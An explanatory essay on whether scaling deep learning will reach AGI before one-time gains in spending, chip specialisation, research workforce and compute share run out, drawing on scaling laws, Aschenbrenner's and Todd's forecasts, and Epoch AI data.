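# Will scaling reach AGI before its one-time gains run out?

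## What does it mean to say that scaling will reach AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that known deep-learning methods are enough, or nearly enough, to build AGI if developers keep adding data and compute. Compute means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training or running a model takes, or the hardware that performs them.

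In 2019 few researchers took seriously the hypothesis that scaling will reach AGI. By 2026 companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres in the belief that something like it is true. *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, argues that developers can collect many of these years' gains only once, and others have since argued the same. Scaling may therefore have limited time to reach AGI. People who accept every number in that argument can still disagree about where it leads, because "scaling" and "AGI" each have several meanings.

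### Training and running a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run trillions of tokens through the network. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The average error is called the loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

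Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but mostly just continues whatever text it is given. Reinforcement learning (RL) refines this model by having it attempt tasks and adjusting it toward the attempts that scored well. Benjamin Todd describes two versions of RL in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers charity 80,000 Hours last updated in October 2026. In the older version, human raters judge which answers are most useful. In the version that took off in 2024, the model writes out a chain of reasoning for a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths puzzle, and training reinforces the chains that reached the correct answer.

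Test-time compute is the compute used to run a model on a problem after training, for example by letting it reason for longer, or by running the same question a thousand times and taking the most common answer. An agent is a model inside a software loop that gives it tools and a memory, so that it can plan, act, look at the result and repeat.

### The scaling law

The idea that all this improves predictably with size rests on measurements of pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law with each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two weren't bottlenecks. The network's shape hardly mattered, and even a fortyfold change in its ratio of width to depth made only a slight difference.

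The exponent for compute, spent in the best way they could find, was about 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and a hundred times multiplies it by about 0.79. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times. Because steady progress on the loss requires exponential growth in inputs, people in the field count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a tenfold change and two are a hundredfold change.

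Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^b is the penalty for having finite data and finite training. If the model keeps growing but the data stays the same, the loss levels off at E + B/D^b. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinite model and infinite data. It corresponds to the unpredictability of text itself, since no amount of intelligence can determine, for example, which name follows "my sister's name is".

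Kaplan's formula for compute has no such floor, though Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend must flatten for this reason. They guessed very roughly that it would flatten at or before a loss of 1.7, a perplexity of about 5.5. So the 0.89 rule can hold only over a limited range. Near the floor, a model's total loss can fall only a little further, because only the part above E shrinks. That may not limit its gains in ability. Kaplan's team suggested that the distance above the floor would be a more meaningful measure than total loss, and that even a small cut in it might bring a large change in quality.

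The 2022 paper is better known for introducing the Chinchilla model and for correcting Kaplan's advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a bit over three times each. They attributed the mistake partly to Kaplan's team using the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule (how the training steps shrink over a run) for every model. Partway through a long run, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end at that point, and this skewed the fit toward larger models. Kaplan's models were also mostly small, many of them under 100 million parameters.

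They then tested the correction by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Google DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and took much less compute to run.

Kaplan's recipe increased training data so slowly that the paper's formulas contradicted each other at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude. The team wondered whether models would have learned all they could from text by then. GPT-4 used 8 to 40 times that much compute, by the estimates Aschenbrenner uses. Much of the apparent limit came from the recipe, and training on more data raised it.

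Aschenbrenner estimates that the Chinchilla correction reduced the compute needed by at least a factor of three. Such gains can be included in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A method that needs a tenth of the arithmetic therefore counts the same as ten times the hardware. Todd estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. When these gains are expressed in orders of magnitude (OOMs), they can be added. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, Aschenbrenner counts 3.5 to 4 OOMs from physical compute and 1 to 2 from algorithms. He separately counts what he calls unhobbling, which means changes that release abilities a model already has, such as step-by-step reasoning or access to tools. He admits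 that these are hard to put on the same scale.

### Why the loss does not tell you what a model can do

Kaplan's exponent, taken at face value, implies that the loss fell to between 50% and 60% of its starting value in the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner describes the same jump as going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. Nothing in the formula connects the two statements, because it has no term for arithmetic or for writing a program that runs.

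Kaplan's team saw the gap and compared it to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show which technologies lie underneath. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, explains the gap by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. Learning how often each letter occurs takes the loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. Spelling and punctuation bring it to 3 or 4, and by about 2 bits the sentences have begun to make sense. After that, small reductions in loss correspond to large changes in what the model writes. A model that guesses "he" or "she" at random and one that always gets it right differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone in a story died ten sentences ago lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. On this account, a model gains most of what people would call understanding from the last small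 reductions in loss.

It is a good argument for not dismissing small improvements, but it gives no schedule. Gwern acknowledges this, saying that nobody seems to know what a further 30% cut in loss would bring. Gwern adds that a model might improve only by learning more surface facts, without ever learning to reason.

A second reason for jumps is that the success rates of individual steps multiply. Todd gives the example of booking a hotel, which takes about twenty steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of such jobs. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82%. A steady fall in the error rate therefore looks to the user like a useless product becoming a useful one.

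Forecasters have misjudged progress on benchmarks. When researchers released MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of it, and its creators thought that scaling alone would be an impractical way to solve it. Within about a year the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. The scaling laws for loss concern a different task, so forecasting a benchmark requires extrapolating results on that benchmark or similar ones, as *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* did for GPT-3's successors.

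So evaluators measure abilities directly. The measure that comes up most in arguments about timing is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. Each task's length is the time human experts need to complete it, and the tasks cover software, machine learning and security. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. In September 2026, the best models had 50% horizons of over 16 hours and 80% horizons of about three hours. These lengths refer to human working time, so a model may take ten minutes or all night to finish a four-hour task.

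### Where the hypothesis came from

The slogan for scaling comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI, Sutton concluded that general methods that can use more computation win in the end, and that search and learning are the two that seem able to use it without limit. In chess, researchers built in human understanding of the game, but a machine relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had beaten hand-built knowledge of words and vocal tracts as early as the 1970s.

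Sutton's claim is weaker than the scaling hypothesis. He did not claim that the general methods of 2019 were the right ones, or that they would reach AGI. His argument rested mainly on the falling price of computation, whereas the recent growth in computation has come mostly from spending more money.

Kaplan's power laws came ten months after Sutton's essay and made the historical pattern something investors could plan around. In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. Gwern's 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, describes the reception as mostly scoffing at the waste. Gwern had also been doubtful and had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but they did not. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do.

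This led Gwern to the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Gwern attributed a weak version to DeepMind, where researchers thought that AGI would need large networks but also a series of separate inventions, roughly one for each thing a brain does. GPT-3 was good evidence that the loss curve continued, but suggestive evidence at best for the strong hypothesis. Its surprise ability showed that scale can produce abilities nobody planned, and that no one could predict which.

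### What "scaling alone" covers

The narrowest reading is that larger pretraining runs alone will reach AGI. The formula above covers only this reading, which few people now defend. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions aimed at people with PhDs in the field, GPT-4 did slightly better than guessing in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to its GPT-4o base model to produce o1, which scored 70%, about level with the PhDs. The jump did not come from a larger pretraining run. Pretraining has still continued to improve models. Todd reports that a much larger run is the leading explanation for why Anthropic's Mythos performed above trend.

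A broader reading is that more compute of every kind, including RL and test-time compute, will reach AGI. On this reading, o1 is a success for scaling. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon reproduced many of its results with close to the simplest version of the method, and o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as OpenAI let it think for up to a hundred times longer. Gwern's strong hypothesis fits this reading, since the essay describes OpenAI's bet in 2020 as simple RL algorithms on top of large, simple networks. But this reading overlooks the research needed to make the kind of training behind o1 work, which it did not seem to do before 2023.

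The loosest reading is that AGI will come if all the inputs keep growing, including research. Aschenbrenner's count includes better algorithms and unhobbling as well as hardware. Todd expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030, reasoning that one has appeared every year or two. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is often listed among the doubters because he said AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs when asked about the limits of language models in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). In the same answer, he said that scaling up, as he uses the term, also involves innovation. His prediction may not differ from Todd's.

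This last reading stretches the word "scaling", which ordinarily means using more of something with much the same method. It amounts to a forecast that a growing effort will keep producing results. Pointing to something today's models lack does little to weaken that forecast, because researchers may supply the missing piece. The forecast would be weakened if the effort stopped growing, so the argument about one-time gains is strongest against this reading.

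### What counts as AGI

Aschenbrenner uses AGI to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Elsewhere in the essay, he also expects it to automate basically every job that people can do remotely, which is a broader definition. AI is strongest in coding and mathematics, which have a lot in common with AI research, so it might meet the first definition while still failing at, say, running a sales team. This gap doesn't worry him much because he expects automated researchers to solve whatever remains. The broader definition is the better test for readers who doubt that they would.

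Todd defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. This is slightly stricter than the usual meaning, which requires only that the system do them as well as humans.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI can do everything human minds have achieved, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expected three to six years between the two, so the choice of definition alone can move a forecast into the next decade.

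Hassabis has the most demanding definition of AGI. In the January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, he said it would need all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to produce a theory like Einstein's or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill on the level of elite athletes. He thought that was five to ten years away. Later that year, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he expected AGI in two to three years and proposed an "Einstein Test" to see whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity.

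AI solved hundreds of open mathematics problems in autumn 2026, and how strongly that counts as evidence of AGI depends on the definition. Under Aschenbrenner's definition it is strong evidence, because it shows skill at hard technical research. Hassabis had said in January that no number of solved Erdős problems (puzzles left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) would count, because the real feat is coming up with the breakthrough conjecture. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI is already here. Legg called that premature in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

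Some researchers have tried to replace these verbal definitions with a measurement. *A Definition of AGI* sets the standard as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from a long-established psychological theory of intelligence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, said the field still lacked a clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, and proposed comparing systems with people on ten cognitive faculties. Separate scores for each ability show how uneven a system is, which matters for systems that can prove theorems but still do badly on a long, messy office project. Listing the abilities does not settle how high each score has to be for a system to count as AGI.

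The easiest version of the claim to defend is that growth in every input will produce Legg's minimal AGI, and the hardest is that larger pretraining runs alone will produce AGI as Hassabis defines it. None of these four people defends the hardest version, and evidence against it barely weakens the easiest.

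## Why would the gains be one-time, and why this decade?

In an addendum to the first essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explains why he stopped doubting that AGI was near. He used to think it wiser to spread the probability over many decades, because singling out the present one looked like the common mistake of thinking one's own time special. But nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so he decided to spread the probability over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute instead of years. Developers are adding OOMs much faster than they used to, and he expects the pace to drop to a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. If the required amount could be almost anything, they are most likely to reach it during the fast years. If they haven't reached it within five to ten years, he thinks AGI might be a long way off.

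### How the OOMs add up

Aschenbrenner's trend rates are about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, roughly a tripling, from physical compute and the same again from better algorithms. The compute rate comes from a decade and a half of records on the largest training runs. The algorithmic rate is less certain. Its best evidence is from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test, fell at about that rate from 2012 to 2021. Estimates for language models are similar but have wider error bars, partly because the leading labs no longer publish their efficiency gains.

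For the four years from GPT-4 to 2027, he looked at likely data centres as well as trend lines. He thought two more OOMs of compute, from a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, were very likely, and three, from a cluster costing over $100 billion, were plausible. He expected algorithms to add between one and three, most likely two. That makes three to six OOMs, and his best guess was about five, a 100,000-fold increase. The trend rates alone would give four, so his best guess leans toward the bigger cluster. With five more OOMs, a lab that took three months to train GPT-4 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

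Aschenbrenner expects more than ten OOMs over the whole decade. Moore's law, the long-running trend of fitting more transistors on a chip, gave 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade at its height, so on these figures this decade would bring as much growth as seven to ten decades of Moore's law. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the ten OOMs include better algorithms and the Moore's law figure doesn't, though researchers were improving algorithms in earlier decades too. For physical compute alone, he puts the current pace at close to five times that of Moore's law.

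### Why the growth has to slow

Much of this growth has come from AI taking a larger share of available resources, and that share cannot go above 100%. If AI uses 1% of a resource, raising its share can supply two more OOMs of growth. At 10% it can supply one, and at 50% only a doubling, or 0.3 of an OOM. Once the share reaches 100%, AI's use can grow only as fast as the total supply. A chart of AI's use may look like a steady exponential until then, so extrapolating the trend would miss the slowdown.

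Todd's article for 80,000 Hours gives two examples of one-time gains. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's leading AI chips. After one more doubling, growth in AI chip production would depend on how fast TSMC can build factories. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so its compute can no longer grow much faster than training compute as a whole.

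Aschenbrenner names three one-time gains, starting with spending. A million dollars for one model used to be outrageous, and he expects clusters costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Spending per model has about one OOM less growth than these figures imply, because a cluster does more than train one model. Todd estimates that a $6 billion training run needs a cluster costing about $60 billion. A trillion dollars is around 1% of world output, so only two more OOMs would be left even if the whole world economy went into a single cluster, and Aschenbrenner thinks that going much above a trillion will be hard. After that, spending can grow only with the economy, at about 2% a year, and a tenfold increase would take 116 years. This assumes that AI short of AGI doesn't make the economy grow much faster.

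The second gain comes from chips specialised for AI. Developers moved from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, and then to versions adapted for the transformer, the network design behind language models. They also cut the storage for each number from 64 or 32 bits to 8, which lets a chip do more arithmetic but with less precision. Each of these steps can happen only once, and the later ones may bring smaller gains. According to figures in Todd's notes, going from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit arithmetic made chips about 10 times faster on average, while specialised 8-bit arithmetic raised the total to only about 12 times. Aschenbrenner expects chips to be fully specialised by the end of the decade, leaving little improvement beyond Moore's law.

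The third one-time gain is the growth of the research effort. Better algorithms get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a steady pace of discovery needs a workforce that keeps multiplying. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000. Aschenbrenner expects most of the talented scientists and engineers who could work on AI to be doing so soon, and he expects progress to slow after that without hitting a hard limit. He calls this the least predictable of the three, and it accounts for most of the spread in his projections for the 2030s.

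He puts unhobbling in the same category, calling it "likely finite". He doesn't argue for this, but it follows fairly naturally from what he means by the word. In 2024 he listed what models lacked: long-term memory, computer use, thinking before answering, and working on a project on their own for a week. A developer can give a model a computer only once. But the list might grow again, because a larger base model may have new abilities to unlock, so it is safer to call unhobbling finite for any one model than for the field.

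### Spreading the uncertainty over OOMs

Using this to forecast AGI also requires a guess about how much effective compute AGI needs. The chance that AGI arrives in a given year is then the probability assigned to each OOM multiplied by the number of OOMs developers cover that year.

Suppose the effective compute needed for AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20 OOMs above GPT-4. Each OOM then has a 5% chance of being the one that reaches AGI. Aschenbrenner's best guess is five OOMs in four years, or 1.25 a year, which gives a 6.25% chance a year. If the pace later falls to 0.25 OOMs a year, about twice that of Moore's law at its best, the chance falls to 1.25% a year, because each OOM takes four years instead of less than ten months.

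Those percentages are estimates made at the start. Someone who has seen ten fast years pass without AGI knows that the first 12.5 OOMs weren't enough, and should raise the odds on the remaining 7.5. For that person, the chance of AGI in the eleventh year is 0.25 out of 7.5, or 3.3%. That is still a steep drop from the 14% that the same reasoning gives for the tenth year. "Bust" therefore means a long but not hopeless wait, since the remaining 7.5 OOMs would take thirty years.

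The table keeps those two speeds, with ten fast years followed by slow ones, and changes the guess about the required amount.

| Required amount, in OOMs above GPT-4 | Chance per year in the fast decade | Chance by the end of that decade | Chance in year 11 if AGI has not come |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 20 | 6.25% | 62.5% | 3.3% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 40 | 3.1% | 31% | 0.9% |
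| Half the chance in the first 5, half in the next 15 | 12.5% for four years, then 4.2% | 75% | 3.3% |
| Evenly spread from 15 to 20 | 0% | 0% | 0%, rising to 5% in year 21 |
| 0 to 20, but with a 30% chance that no amount is enough | 4.4% | 44% | 1.6% |

Seen from the start, a fast year is five times as likely to bring AGI as a slow one in the first two rows. That ratio depends only on the two speeds. The chance of AGI this decade depends almost entirely on the guess about the required amount, and it is 75% in one row of the table and zero in another. In the second row, AGI probably won't arrive this decade, but each year of the decade is still more likely to bring it than any later year. Aschenbrenner makes a similarly modest claim, that people can reasonably disagree about the median date but the single most likely year should fall late this decade or so.

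The argument fails in the fourth row, because someone confident that AGI needs at least 15 more OOMs should expect no AGI from the present build-up and put all the probability on the slow years. In the last row, the 30% chance that no amount of compute is enough grows to 53% after ten fast years without AGI. A failed build-up would be evidence that something other than compute was missing, which makes the "bust" deeper for anyone who takes that possibility seriously.

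Dwarkesh Patel restated the argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He calls AGI timelines "very lognormal", meaning that the probability peaks early and then trails off over a long time. He writes that after 2030 progress will have to come mostly from algorithms, the easy ones will be gone, and the yearly chance of AGI "craters". Yet he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032, just after the fast years end, so he thinks AI may well still lack this crucial ability when progress slows.

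### Earlier forecasts built the same way

The choice of unit also mattered in forecasts made before Aschenbrenner's. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson estimated the chance of AGI using only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and the fact that AGI hadn't arrived. He treated this history as a series of failed trials. If each trial is a year of research and the first had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI, then after *n* failed years the next year's chance is 1 in (300 + *n*). By 2021 that was about 1 in 365, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

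Davidson then redefined a trial. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8% when he counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, and to 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. He chose percentages because he didn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take. Aschenbrenner uses orders of magnitude (OOMs) for the same reason. A tenfold increase in compute amounts to 231 successive 1% increases, so growth of half an OOM a year produces about 116 trials a year, while 2% annual growth produces two.

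The jump from 4% to 15% overstates the effect of changing the unit, because the compute version also gives half its weight to a later starting date and so counts fewer past failures. The rise to 8% shows that effect better. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists the model's weaknesses, including that it ignores how close existing systems are to AGI. This omission made its near-term numbers too high in 2021, when systems were weak, and would be a poor reason to keep them low now.

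Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, from the early 2020s, was closer to Aschenbrenner's method. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes it, Cotra projected the growth of effective compute and compared it with a weighted average of five guesses about how much AGI would need, one of them based on the computing capacity of the human brain. The forecast centred on the 2050s. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), most of its premises held up well, but its date was about twenty years too late.

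An error that large is easy to make with this kind of calculation, because the date depends on the pace as well as the amount required. Misjudging the required amount by five OOMs moves the date by four years at a pace of 1.25 OOMs a year, and by twenty years at 0.25 OOMs a year.

### Todd's window and his three scenarios

Todd's version, updated in October 2026, draws on two more years of evidence and predicts a more gradual slowdown. He projects that by around 2028 it will be possible to train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, or about 5.5 OOMs, close to Aschenbrenner's figure for the end of 2027. The total compute for training and running AI is growing about threefold a year, and he expects it to keep that pace until at least 2028, then run into limits on chips and electricity. In his pessimistic case, it would then grow by only about 50% a year, and progress that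 used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply, the same progress would take five to seven years.

Threefold growth a year is 0.48 OOMs and 50% a year is 0.18, so the compute part of the pace would fall by a factor of about 2.7. That is a smaller drop than in the worked case above, and Todd expects it to come gradually. He still concludes that the yearly chance of AGI falls substantially if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by some point between 2028 and 2032. He treats those years as the deadline for AI to earn enough to pay for its next round of training, before that round becomes unaffordable, and to start contributing to research, before the supply of human researchers runs short.

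He describes three futures, on the assumption that nobody imposes a major pause:

- In the fast scenario, at roughly 40%, AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, perhaps as early as 2027.
- In the medium one, at roughly 30%, it hasn't arrived by 2029 and progress begins to slow, but developers are close enough to get there before 2036.
- The remaining 30% covers everything else, mainly a long scenario in which AI becomes very good at well-defined tasks but not at long, ill-defined ones, and the economy cannot supply enough compute to close the gap soon.

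Todd says that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so they are too imprecise to distinguish his view from the one in the first row of the table, for example. Aschenbrenner's slogan also leaves little room for the medium scenario, in which AGI is late but not by much. This scenario is possible because the delay from a slowdown is proportional to how much progress remains. If one OOM is left when the pace drops to 0.25 OOMs a year, AGI arrives four years later, which almost nobody would call a bust.

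### Do OOMs measure the right thing?

Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude leave out unhobbling, but his forecast depends on it to turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague. He gives several estimates of its size. Training on human feedback made a small model as popular with raters as one more than 100 times larger. On mathematics, step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a tenfold increase in compute. On METR's agent tasks, the same GPT-4 base model went from 5% to 20% with the training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with later training and better tools.

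These gains are real, but each figure holds for only one test. A change that raters value as much as two OOMs of compute may not help someone who needs a proof checked. Some of the conversions also come from very different systems. To estimate the gains from longer thinking, Aschenbrenner borrows a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace one OOM of training compute. If language models followed the same rule, four OOMs of extra thinking would equal about three of training. He presents this as hypothetical, but three OOMs is more than half of his four-year total.

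Aschenbrenner adds the orders of magnitude gained from algorithms to those gained from hardware, but the sum is exact only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale and for every ability. He notes that the Chinchilla correction saves a larger proportion in larger training runs. Other improvements may help with only some abilities, or may depend on a kind of data that runs out. The two gains also depend on each other, because researchers need compute to test ideas, and Todd expects slower growth in compute to slow algorithmic progress.

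All this weakens a forecast like "AGI by 2027" more than it weakens the argument about one-time gains. If the true total for the four years were three OOMs or seven, the date would move a lot, but growth would still be fast now and slower once the shares could rise no further. The dependence between compute and algorithms even strengthens the argument, because both would slow together.

A harder problem is that the required amount of compute may not lie anywhere on the scale. The range of 0 to 20 OOMs isn't entirely arbitrary. In the debate over Cotra's report, some participants took a brute-force rerun of evolution, at about 10^43 operations, as a soft upper limit on what AGI could need, because evolution did produce intelligence. That is about 18 OOMs above GPT-4. But the limit applies to evolution, and a neural network trained on text could stop improving well short of AGI, however much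 compute it was given. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends Cotra against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, arguing that most of his criticism concerns assumptions her report doesn't make, including assumptions about how its compute estimates lead to an overall date. That defence is fair, but it leaves open the last row of the table, where some of the probability belongs to the possibility that no amount of compute is enough.

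Kannegieter focused mostly on this in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). He argued that language models couldn't reason, that they made things up, that much human expertise was never written down, and that fixing this would take new tools and more time as well as scale. He also pointed out that Aschenbrenner's case for unhobbling is full of phrases like "it could" and "it seems possible". His examples have held up poorly. He cited GPT-4's failures at multiplying long numbers, but two years later models were solving open problems in mathematics. His claim that scale alone wouldn't be enough has held up better, because the reasoning models that came soon afterwards needed a new kind of training.

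Suppose AGI requires one more advance as fundamental as the transformer. Todd estimates that such advances occur about once every ten years. If they arrive at random at that rate, regardless of spending, the chance of getting one is about 63% this decade and, if it doesn't come, 63% again in the next, so there would be no reason to single out the 2020s. But if ideas come faster with more researchers and experiments, the argument about one-time gains applies to ideas too, because neither the number of researchers nor the number of experiments can keep growing at its current rate.

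## How much longer can spending, chips and electricity grow this fast?

Since 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Estimates for recent language models are as high as fivefold a year. Each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, ran them 1.53 times as long and bought chips that were 1.41 times as fast. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6 rather than 4.2 because some models lack data on one or more of the three factors. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 40% of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips.

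Todd's notes for 80,000 Hours break down the same growth by spending. Spending on training rose 2.5-fold a year, chips improved 1.3-fold, and adapting them better to AI added another 1.3-fold gain. The two accounts roughly agree, since using 1.69 times as many chips for 1.53 times as long means paying for 2.6 times as many chip-hours. In both accounts, around two-thirds or more of the growth came from buying more chip time, and part of the rest came from specialising chips for AI, which developers can do only once.

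### How long a training run can usefully last

A lab that wants to release a model on a certain date can get more compute out of the same number of chips by starting training earlier, but it then has to use older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing and algorithms become three times as efficient, so a lab that waits a year gets about four times as much out of each dollar.

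In a simple version of this trade-off, a run of *T* years is worth *T* / 4.05^*T*, where 4.05^*T* is the efficiency lost by starting *T* years before the release. This value is highest when *T* is 1/ln(4.05), or about 0.715 years. That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's median estimate of the longest run worth doing.

A training run of six or twelve months is worth about 94% as much as one of the best length. Going from three months to nine triples the compute but raises the value by only half, so labs have little reason to extend runs to the end of the range.

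Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend they would reach the maximum around May 2027, though Epoch's 90% range is August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold a year to about 2.7-fold. Labs can make up the difference by using more chips for each run, but that is more expensive.

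### How much of the world's compute the labs can take

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the chip that led the 2023 surge in AI hardware. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, triple the total a year earlier.

The world's total AI computing power probably won't triple in a year again. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If chips equivalent to about 13 million H100s were sold in 2025 and sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world total will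 grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, with growth then slowing toward 2.5-fold a year.

The leading labs are growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Compute grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's data-centre capacity as 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Over those two years its power capacity grew about ninefold and its compute about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

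AI labs' compute can grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a while because the labs started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range depends mostly on how long chips take to go into use after they are sold. Including the labs inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems and models for images, biology and robotics.

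Epoch gives a deliberately simple example of how fast this headroom could run out. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share grows by a third a year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The table starts from the same 20% at the end of 2025 and also includes results for the lower growth rate in the world's compute.

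| Yearly growth of the two labs' compute | Yearly growth of world AI compute | Their share reaches 50% | Their share reaches 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | Early 2029 | Late 2030 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | End of 2030 | Mid-2033 |

The middle row is closest to the latest rates. In that scenario, two companies would have to outbid nearly everyone else for chips within about two years, and there are signs that this has begun. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the early months of 2026. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent capacity from xAI, a competitor, including all of its Colossus 1 data centre.

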